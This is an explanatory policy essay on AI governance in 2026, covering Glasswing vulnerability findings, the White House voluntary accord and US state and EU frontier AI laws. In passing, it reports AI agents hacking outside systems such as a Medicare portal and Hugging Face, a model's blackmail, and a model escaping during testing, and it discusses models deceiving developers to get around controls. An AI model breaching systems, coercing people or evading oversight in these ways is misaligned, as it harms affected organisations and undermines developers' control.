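Outside assessments support Anthropic's warning. Epoch AI distinguishes between finding a flaw and exploiting it, or working out how to use it in an attack. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The British government's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, based on its own tests, which included simulated attacks with many steps.

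The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level. But Glasswing also led to much more spending on the search for flaws, so earlier models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. AISLE, a start-up, says even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

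The warning created demand for the model. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes major companies and governments "clamoring" for such systems to learn what they would face once attackers had them. Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners, who had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities by June, when Anthropic was widening the project (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026). That month Anthropic also released Mythos 5, which was modestly better at hacking than the model it had restricted in April. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme and offered access in three tiers, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

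Beck's claim holds up well here, except that Anthropic warned about its own product, and the warning created demand for that product. Complaints about pesticides, by contrast, created work for toxicologists, most of whom did not sell pesticides.

It would be unfair to infer that this was the purpose, because holding back a model costs a company sales and Anthropic gave much of the early access away. Defenders also had good reason to hurry. Axios notes that third-party testing found OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber just as powerful as Mythos, although Epoch AI thinks some such comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Either way, keeping the model entirely to itself would have let Anthropic give software companies only a little more time.

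### Too many flaws to fix

Finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. Much of the world's software depends on open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The maintainers who look after these programs are often volunteers.

In November, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck concluded that Glasswing was overwhelming maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records, of which only 217 are marked as fixed. Between September and November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Poireault (2026) brought these figures to a wider audience in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

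The comparison is harsher than the evidence justifies. Most of the 37,966 findings are candidates that no human has checked, and maintainers cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German website KIberblick, compared Garrity's figures with Anthropic's and found that 217 covers only the flaws marked "fixed" in one ledger. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws that maintainers have patched. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and promotes its own products at the end of its article, but KIberblick also runs a competing service that uses AI to look for flaws.

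Readers can compare Anthropic's own figures with those from May, which Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

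On these numbers, maintainers are still fixing flaws, and the share of reported flaws they have patched has doubled. But the number of reported flaws awaiting a patch has tripled, so Garrity is right about the burden. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches, according to an Anthropic update quoted on longform.social.

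The quality of the findings is also in dispute. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to check findings, and they confirmed 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 they reviewed. The confirmed findings include real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer sees no need to fix. The rate does not cover the 3,225 findings that went directly to maintainers without this check.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had assessed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity. Curl is a hard case, because few programs have been searched for flaws by so many people and tools. Even so, Stenberg had to do the checking that the outside firms do elsewhere.

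Anthropic says its limiting factor is the number of people available to check findings. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The post announces OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's strongest models regularly scan a project and the project's maintainers assess the results themselves. The shortage of human reviewers has thus led to more AI scanning and shifted more of the reviewing to maintainers, which is very close to what Beck had in mind.

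The project does more than treat symptoms, though Beck would probably have said that was all it did. A patch removes a flaw permanently, unlike a stronger pesticide, which has to be sprayed again the next year. Some of the flaws had survived for years in heavily tested programs and would have been dangerous whoever found them. But patches cannot stop each new generation of models from making the remaining flaws easier to exploit.

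The results also depend on who receives the reports. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, describe a collaboration shortly before Glasswing in which an earlier Claude model found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, almost a fifth of the number of high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla pays engineers to deal with such reports. Large partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may also have fixed many flaws in their own products without announcing it, so the public figures could understate what Glasswing achieved.

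### What the companies leave out

Monsanto's part in the glyphosate review became public only through a lawsuit. By comparison, AI companies disclose a great deal voluntarily. Anthropic reported the blackmail when it launched the model in question, and OpenAI has published reports of incidents that gave governments reasons to regulate it. Advertising does not easily explain all of this. The companies can also search records that nobody else could, revealing some harms that would otherwise stay hidden.

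OpenAI chose which 19 cases to publish and has not said how many others it considered and left out, so the cases do not show how often its agents misbehave. If the total rises, readers cannot tell whether the models are getting worse or the monitoring is getting better.

Anthropic has partly solved this problem for software flaws. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the details. This lets the company keep a dangerous flaw secret at first. Once the details are published, anyone can recalculate the hash to check that the company has not altered them. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, the entry stays in the list with a note. A company could do the same for incidents, although this would not reveal any that it never entered.

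Companies also choose which dangers to study. OpenAI's reports cover misalignment, in which a model does something its developer did not intend. A model that does exactly what an employer wants and makes a whole profession redundant falls outside their scope. The scientists at Asilomar similarly limited themselves to laboratory hazards. Both choices are understandable and have produced useful safeguards, but they leave the larger social effects to people with much less access to the evidence.

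Outside researchers can study only what reaches the public. The group that studied the German wiki could recover thousands of deleted posts, but it had no access to the training records that might explain why the agents wrote them. OpenAI had those records and, by its own account, saw the posts as another instance of behaviour it had already documented.

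## The White House AI accord of September 2026

OpenAI and its competitors had mostly chosen themselves how to handle their agents' break-ins and what to tell the public. By September 2026, politicians in Washington had to decide whether that was good enough. On 29 September, President Donald Trump invited the heads of the largest AI companies to lunch, and he and six executives signed a short list of voluntary controls that he called "morally binding". Earlier that day, a Republican had blocked a Democratic senator's request for the Senate to pass a bill that would have made safety rules compulsory.

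### Four layers of control

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". It consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names six signatories besides Trump: chief executives Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD also attended the lunch, but their companies are not among the six.

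Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes most of the text. Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of control:

1. Staff monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and after release. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
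2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the monitoring works.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety.

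The newspaper overstates the agreement by saying that it "mandates" these measures. *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, uses "urges" and "asks", and Mascellino confirms that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. None of the four clauses sets a penalty or requires a company to tell the government or the public what its auditor found. If an auditor discovers that a company's monitoring has failed, the finding goes to the company's own directors, who decide how to respond.

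The third clause is also narrower than it looks, because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what is intended. An ambitious monitoring system that sometimes breaks down might therefore fail the audit, even though a weak one that works as designed would pass. The accord sets no capability thresholds and no conditions under which a company should stop training a model. In these respects it requires less than the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written for themselves.

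The accord's main contribution is that six competitors made the same promise at the same time, so a company that hires an outside auditor need not worry that its rivals are avoiding the expense. But the cost of an audit was never a serious obstacle for firms of this size. The accord leaves out the expensive forms of restraint, such as delaying a model, which are the ones that competition discourages.

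Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) that the signatories never defined who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then be hired to judge them. It could also agree to examine only a few risks, and customers might take its favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants assessors to disclose their business ties, publish their methods and have their own work reviewed, with formal accreditation where appropriate.

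Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from such rules. Accreditation would probably favour established audit firms over the research groups that now test models for dangerous abilities. Desai acknowledges that auditors know how to examine a company's procedures, while technical evaluators know how models behave. Her criticism is still right, because two companies could both keep the promise, one with a thorough investigation and the other with a formality, and outsiders could not tell which was which.

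The word "independent" is just as vague when it describes the board committee. Zuckerberg told reporters that auditors would check the companies' procedures and report back to their boards. He has long controlled a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can in effect choose the directors who would oversee him and receive the auditors' reports.

### The bill that Ted Cruz blocked

The Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, came from Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) independently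 reports the exchange and summarises the bill, which differed from the accord on nearly every important point.

| | The accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | None | Enforceable standards |
| Who sets the standards | The companies, at regular meetings | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Who examines models or controls from outside | An auditor or evaluator that the company works with | The board, with access at least 45 days before a model's release |
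| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before it told the Australian agency. If the reporting rule's 30-day deadline ran from the moment a company identified an incident, OpenAI could have taken 29 days and still met it. The rule might have made more difference to the episode on the German wiki, which OpenAI had treated as a research matter. A law would have to define an incident, so the company could no longer decide by itself that such an episode was only research.

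One senator stopped the bill, but this is weak evidence of how much support it had. The bill did not yet have a number, and hardly any contested legislation could pass by unanimous consent. Two weeks earlier the Senate had blocked a Republican proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act from John Kennedy of Louisiana, in the same way, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Warner said that no member of either party he had spoken to thought Congress could do without a law. He may well be right, but senators who want a law can still disagree about what to put in it.

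Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He said that a federal law must also deal with the "patchwork" of state AI laws, and that Congress should not legislate hastily or without both parties. He also described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

The complaint about haste is reasonable, since Warner wanted the Senate to create a new regulator without the usual committee work. But Cruz chairs the committee that would have done much of that work, and the slower route was also blocked. On the morning of the lunch, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz's negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill. Both senators said the committee would not act before the election on 3 November, and Cruz said the delay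 frustrated him.

The negotiators had been discussing a substantial measure. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a mid-September draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. According to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks. Its support may have been self-interested, since a company might accept a stricter regulator in exchange for a single federal law replacing many state ones. Even so, it shows that at least one of the companies Congress would have regulated was not the main obstacle.

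Support for compulsory rules also crossed party lines. On the day of the lunch, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued in the *Washington Post* that companies should have to test frontier models before release, on national security grounds. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, took a middle position, suggesting that legislators first find out which rules the industry thought it could work under and then perhaps develop a certificate like those companies earn for quality management. On this view, the accord could be a first draft of a law. The signatories themselves wrote that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

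### What the president's signature added

None of the six companies needed the president's permission to hire an auditor or set up a board committee. His signature officially endorsed their own measures, and several of them openly wanted public trust. Under the accord, companies should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said that safety "is how trust is earned".

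Trump's defense of the accord closely resembles what Beck called borrowed legitimacy, in which politicians make a firm's decisions acceptable by justifying them. Trump compared the accord to a constitution, pointed out that he had signed it "as president", and called it "a form of protection". When reporters asked why anyone should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people."

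Beck describes politicians who defend a decision after a firm has made it, when they can at least find out what it was. Trump instead lent his authority in advance, to decisions about models that nobody had yet trained. This difference is important because a minister who defends a chemical plant knows roughly what it emits, whereas Trump could not have known what the next generation of models would do. The accord also gives the government no right to find out.

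The accord also benefited Trump by letting him show that he had acted without supporting a regulation he disliked. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and Reuters noted that opposition to data centres was a problem for Republicans. The run of incidents involving AI agents had increased the pressure on the administration to respond. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that his adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. That credit may hurt Trump if an agent from one of the six companies causes serious harm, because voters will remember that he vouched for it.

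Amodei was less satisfied than Sacks and told reporters that the accord was only "a start", which was consistent with his later call for government powers to block dangerous models. He still signed, which helped Trump present a divided industry as one that could govern itself. A company that wants regulation takes a risk when it joins a voluntary scheme, because opponents of regulation can cite the scheme as proof that no law is needed. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, came close to making this argument that afternoon. He praised the industry's "robust internal controls" and promised only that Congress would "continue to assess and further deliberate".

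Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, doubted that companies preparing for the largest share sales in history would put safety ahead of their share price. That week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would postpone its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that he also saw a conflict between safety and selling shares. On the day of the lunch, however, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer depends on an internal team with the power to get problems fixed, but if the report is right, OpenAI's executives ignored people inside the company who had already seen the danger.

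The libertarian Cato Institute took a more favourable view. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left some questions unanswered. The Asilomar scientists' rules are a precedent for this approach because they also began as a voluntary agreement. But the National Institutes of Health could enforce those rules through its grants, and the accord has no equivalent means of enforcement.

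### Unwilling or unable

In the first of Beck's three futures, governments leave production to industry and end up denying risks that they could reduce only by interfering. Much of what happened on 29 September looks like this. Trump promised that morning not to "stifle" the technology. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), Vice President JD Vance praises the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Cruz's argument about China is a modern version of a claim Beck knew, that competition leaves a country little choice.

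The government acknowledged the risks. Trump signed a document that names biological and chemical threats and models that hack other people's systems. Beck expected governments to deny such risks because he thought admitting them would oblige governments to act. The accord suggests that a government can instead admit the danger and make companies responsible for dealing with it.

A stronger objection is that Beck describes a state that has lost control, whereas the US government declined to use the control it had. In Beck's account, politicians who want to intervene come up against industry's freedom to invest. In this case, some of the industry's own executives asked for regulation and politicians refused. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the executives' increasingly urgent warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington".

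The companies that build AI received only a request, though Trump had other options. He could have backed Warner's bill or pressed Republicans to finish the one that Cruz was negotiating. He could not have created a licensing system for AI by himself, but he could have attached safety conditions to federal contracts without Congress. He signed two executive orders on AI that day, one about a new government website that uses AI and the other requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the second order as the start of an era.

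The companies themselves seem to have believed that the government could still regulate them. Three days after the lunch, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were bracing for a Congress controlled by Democrats. They would have had little reason to worry about an election if Washington had lost that power.

The accord is therefore better evidence that the government chose restraint than that it lost power. That makes the accord easier to reverse than Beck's theory would suggest. It also makes the administration more responsible for the result, because it has to show that it had good reasons not to act, while a government that was unable to act may deserve sympathy when something goes wrong.

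Some of the reasons for preferring a voluntary scheme to a law were good. Nobody yet knows how to measure the most serious risks reliably, so a hurried law might require the wrong tests for years. A voluntary scheme is quicker to set up and easier to correct. Competition with China is a weaker objection to Warner's bill, because giving a government board access to a model 45 days before release need not stop a company from training the next one. It might delay a product by some weeks, although companies could presumably use part of that time for their own final tests.

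The public had no say in the accord. The lunch took place behind closed doors, and the accord appeared later that day, already signed. Reporters questioned Trump for about half an hour on the White House driveway while the executives stood behind him. Roll Call described the public as increasingly sceptical of AI. Voters in ten states expressed their views on data centres at the polls in November, but no ballot included the question of whether AI companies should police themselves.

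Trump told reporters he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, and Open Magazine reported that the White House was weighing whether to give the accord legal force. By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. All three are government officials and could in principle demand information that the accord lets companies withhold.

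Beck thought governments lose their freedom to act as more money comes to depend on a technology, and he may still turn out to be right if they wait. In the week of the lunch, Reuters reported that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, while the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Once pension funds and ordinary savers own shares in these companies, a president who wants to block a model will also have to consider their losses.

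## State and European laws on company-written safety rules

The White House accord was only morally binding, but three American states and the European Union had already passed laws on how AI companies manage dangerous models. These laws are a test of Beck's second future, in which parliaments take control of technology. He expected such control to bring obstruction and bureaucracy. The American laws have almost the opposite problem, because they require companies to publish and follow safety rules but let the companies decide most of what those rules say.

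### Three states with nearly the same law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text. The act covers any company that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

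A large developer must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the act's name for a frontier safety policy. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

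New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the three state laws define the companies they cover in materially identical terms. The laws differ more in their deadlines, fines and inspection provisions, and the European rules differ from all three.

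| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the regulator |
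| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | No minimum |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Who may inspect | No one under the act | No one under the act | An independent auditor hired by the company | The EU's AI Office and experts it appoints |

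All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their fines are small for companies of this size. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company that could have to pay it.

### What the states leave to the companies

None of the three laws sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" capability thresholds and safeguards. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, but does not specify any particular threshold. A company may still release a model that crosses a threshold if its own framework allows this.

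Legislators had considered stricter rules. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that would have barred a company from releasing a model if the company itself judged that the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the original fines were up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final act omits the ban, and its maximum fines are a tenth as large. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* recounts that early proposals in California included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems.

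California's and New York's legislators wrote into their acts that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislators were concerned that some companies did not report enough, so they made the practice compulsory.

There is a good argument for this restraint. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge had stopped being informative by early 2026, so a 2025 statute requiring such a test would have been out of date within months. A legislature can reasonably require companies to explain their methods before it knows enough to prescribe better ones.

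Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to promise little. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic changed its strictest safeguards from commitments to recommendations. There is no evidence that the law caused this, and Anthropic gave other reasons. But the change reduced what California could hold the company to, and it was lawful as long as Anthropic published it with a justification.

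The duty to report incidents is also narrow, despite the short deadlines. It covers harm from a catastrophe, and theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model if either injures or kills someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. None of the three laws would have required the company to report the breach unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

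All three states exempt the reports that companies file from freedom of information requests, so the public will learn little from them. Officials will instead publish anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Members of the public can also report incidents, but only if they find out about them.

### Protection for insiders

Beck wanted employees to have a right to criticise their own company, and SB 53 creates a limited version of that right. A company may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a violation of the act. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has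 to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

The act defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a danger while working on something else may therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. This is a serious gap, because much of what these companies do is dangerous but legal. The act also doesn't protect covered employees who tell a newspaper.

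Illinois's whistleblower rules are similar to California's but do not include the special burden of proof. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In Europe, a 2019 directive protects people, including contractors, who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool.

### What the Illinois audit adds

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* settles several questions that the White House accord left open. From January 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who understand frontier model safety, and has a right to see all the material it reasonably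 needs, including unredacted versions of published documents.

A company can protect its secrets by making auditors work on its premises or forbidding them to take copies. Within 30 days of receiving the auditors' report, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state is entitled only to a redacted version.

The auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own framework, not whether the framework is good. But the audit also covers the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and checking such a statement properly would require examining the evidence behind it. A determined auditor could therefore investigate whether a model is as safe as the company says, though a cautious one might only confirm that the right documents exist.

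Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable auditors. Financial auditors may know too little about AI, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence from the companies. The legislature allowed some time to address this. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and responded to concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications and the protection of proprietary information.

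### Where Europe goes further

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". GPAI Safeguards, a compliance website, puts the threshold for the extra duties at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

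Signing a voluntary code can help a company show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a company to have a "state-of-the-art" safety framework that justifies its approach as well as describing it. The company must justify its criteria for accepting a risk, estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk, and explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model. It must also carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. If the risk is unacceptable by the company's own criteria,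 it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

Signatories also have to report serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting* (2025), they must submit a first report within two to 15 days, updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is worded as a "request", but a company that refuses can be fined. Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at over €9 billion.

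Signatories send the AI Office their full framework but publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so European companies and citizens see less than the regulator does. Under American state law, the public can read more, but officials have much less power to act on what companies disclose.

The AI Office also has few people to exercise its powers. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites the group Pour Demain's recommendation that it have at least 160 staff by 2030. The office may have too few experts to check what the companies send, whereas Beck worried that official experts would become too powerful.

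### Enforced self-regulation

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed combining company rules with state power in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), under a scheme they call enforced self-regulation. Each company writes rules for its own operations, and a public agency approves them or sends them back for improvement. A company that proposes nothing adequate faces harsher standard rules. Each company's own compliance staff do most of the inspecting and must tell the agency if managers overrule them. The agency checks that these staff do their job, and breaking the approved rules is an offence.

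The proposal is attractive for AI because companies know their own models best. Ayres and Braithwaite also recognised that companies might write rules to suit themselves, which is why the agency's approval is so important.

In California and New York, the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own safety framework, but no official has to agree beforehand that the framework is adequate. Illinois adds an inspector, who also has to take the company's rules largely as they are, so none of the three laws combines enforcement with official approval of the rules.

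The European rules come closest to the system Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. The AI Office receives the full framework, can judge it against an outside standard and can demand changes. But a company does not need the office's approval before it releases a model, as it would under their proposal. California and Illinois also fall short of the proposal, because they protect safety staff who tell the government when managers overrule them but do not require staff to do so.

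### A policy weakened just before a release

Suppose a company drops a safeguard from its published policy eight days before releasing a model that would have needed it. The timing is realistic, since Anthropic narrowed its security standard that long before a launch in May 2025.

In California, the company must publish the new policy and its reasons within 30 days, which could be 22 days after the release. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment by the day of the release. If it implied that the old safeguard was still in place, the Attorney General could sue the company for making a misleading statement. If it described the new policy accurately and gave its reasons on time, it would probably have complied. The Attorney General might argue that the old policy remained binding until the new one was public, but the act doesn't settle this. Either way, the penalty is a fine, and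 no one can use the act to delay the model's release.

New York has the same 30-day rule. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model there. The statement mainly lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it is closer to registration than to getting a licence. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make further rules and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. That could help the office learn of changes sooner, but it still could not veto them.

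In Illinois, an auditor might review the episode months later and find that the company had released the model before formally changing the policy, or had never published a justification. If the paperwork was in order, the auditor would have little basis for reporting a violation, even if the missing safeguard was essential.

In Europe, a company that had signed the code would have to record how and why it changed the policy, and give the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming it. The office would then receive the text by the second Monday, the day before the release. Signatories must also confirm their framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but it is unclear whether a later update restarts that period. The office could dispute that the weaker policy was still state of the art, test the model, and ask the company to restore the safeguard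 or withdraw the model. The Commission is the only authority in the four regimes with an explicit power to take the model off the market, but because the office could hardly do all this in a day, the Commission would almost certainly have to use that power after the release.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the right to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

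In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) describes the two cases, in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face and an Anthropic model accessed three organisations without authorisation. The AI Office demanded more documents because it judged those the companies had disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

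Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The act's duties concern models on the European market, and a model that escapes during testing may not be on any market yet. The European regulator, which has the strongest powers, may therefore be unable to use them on some of the most worrying incidents. The American state laws explicitly cover the risks of internal use, but the states can do little more than collect reports and seek fines.

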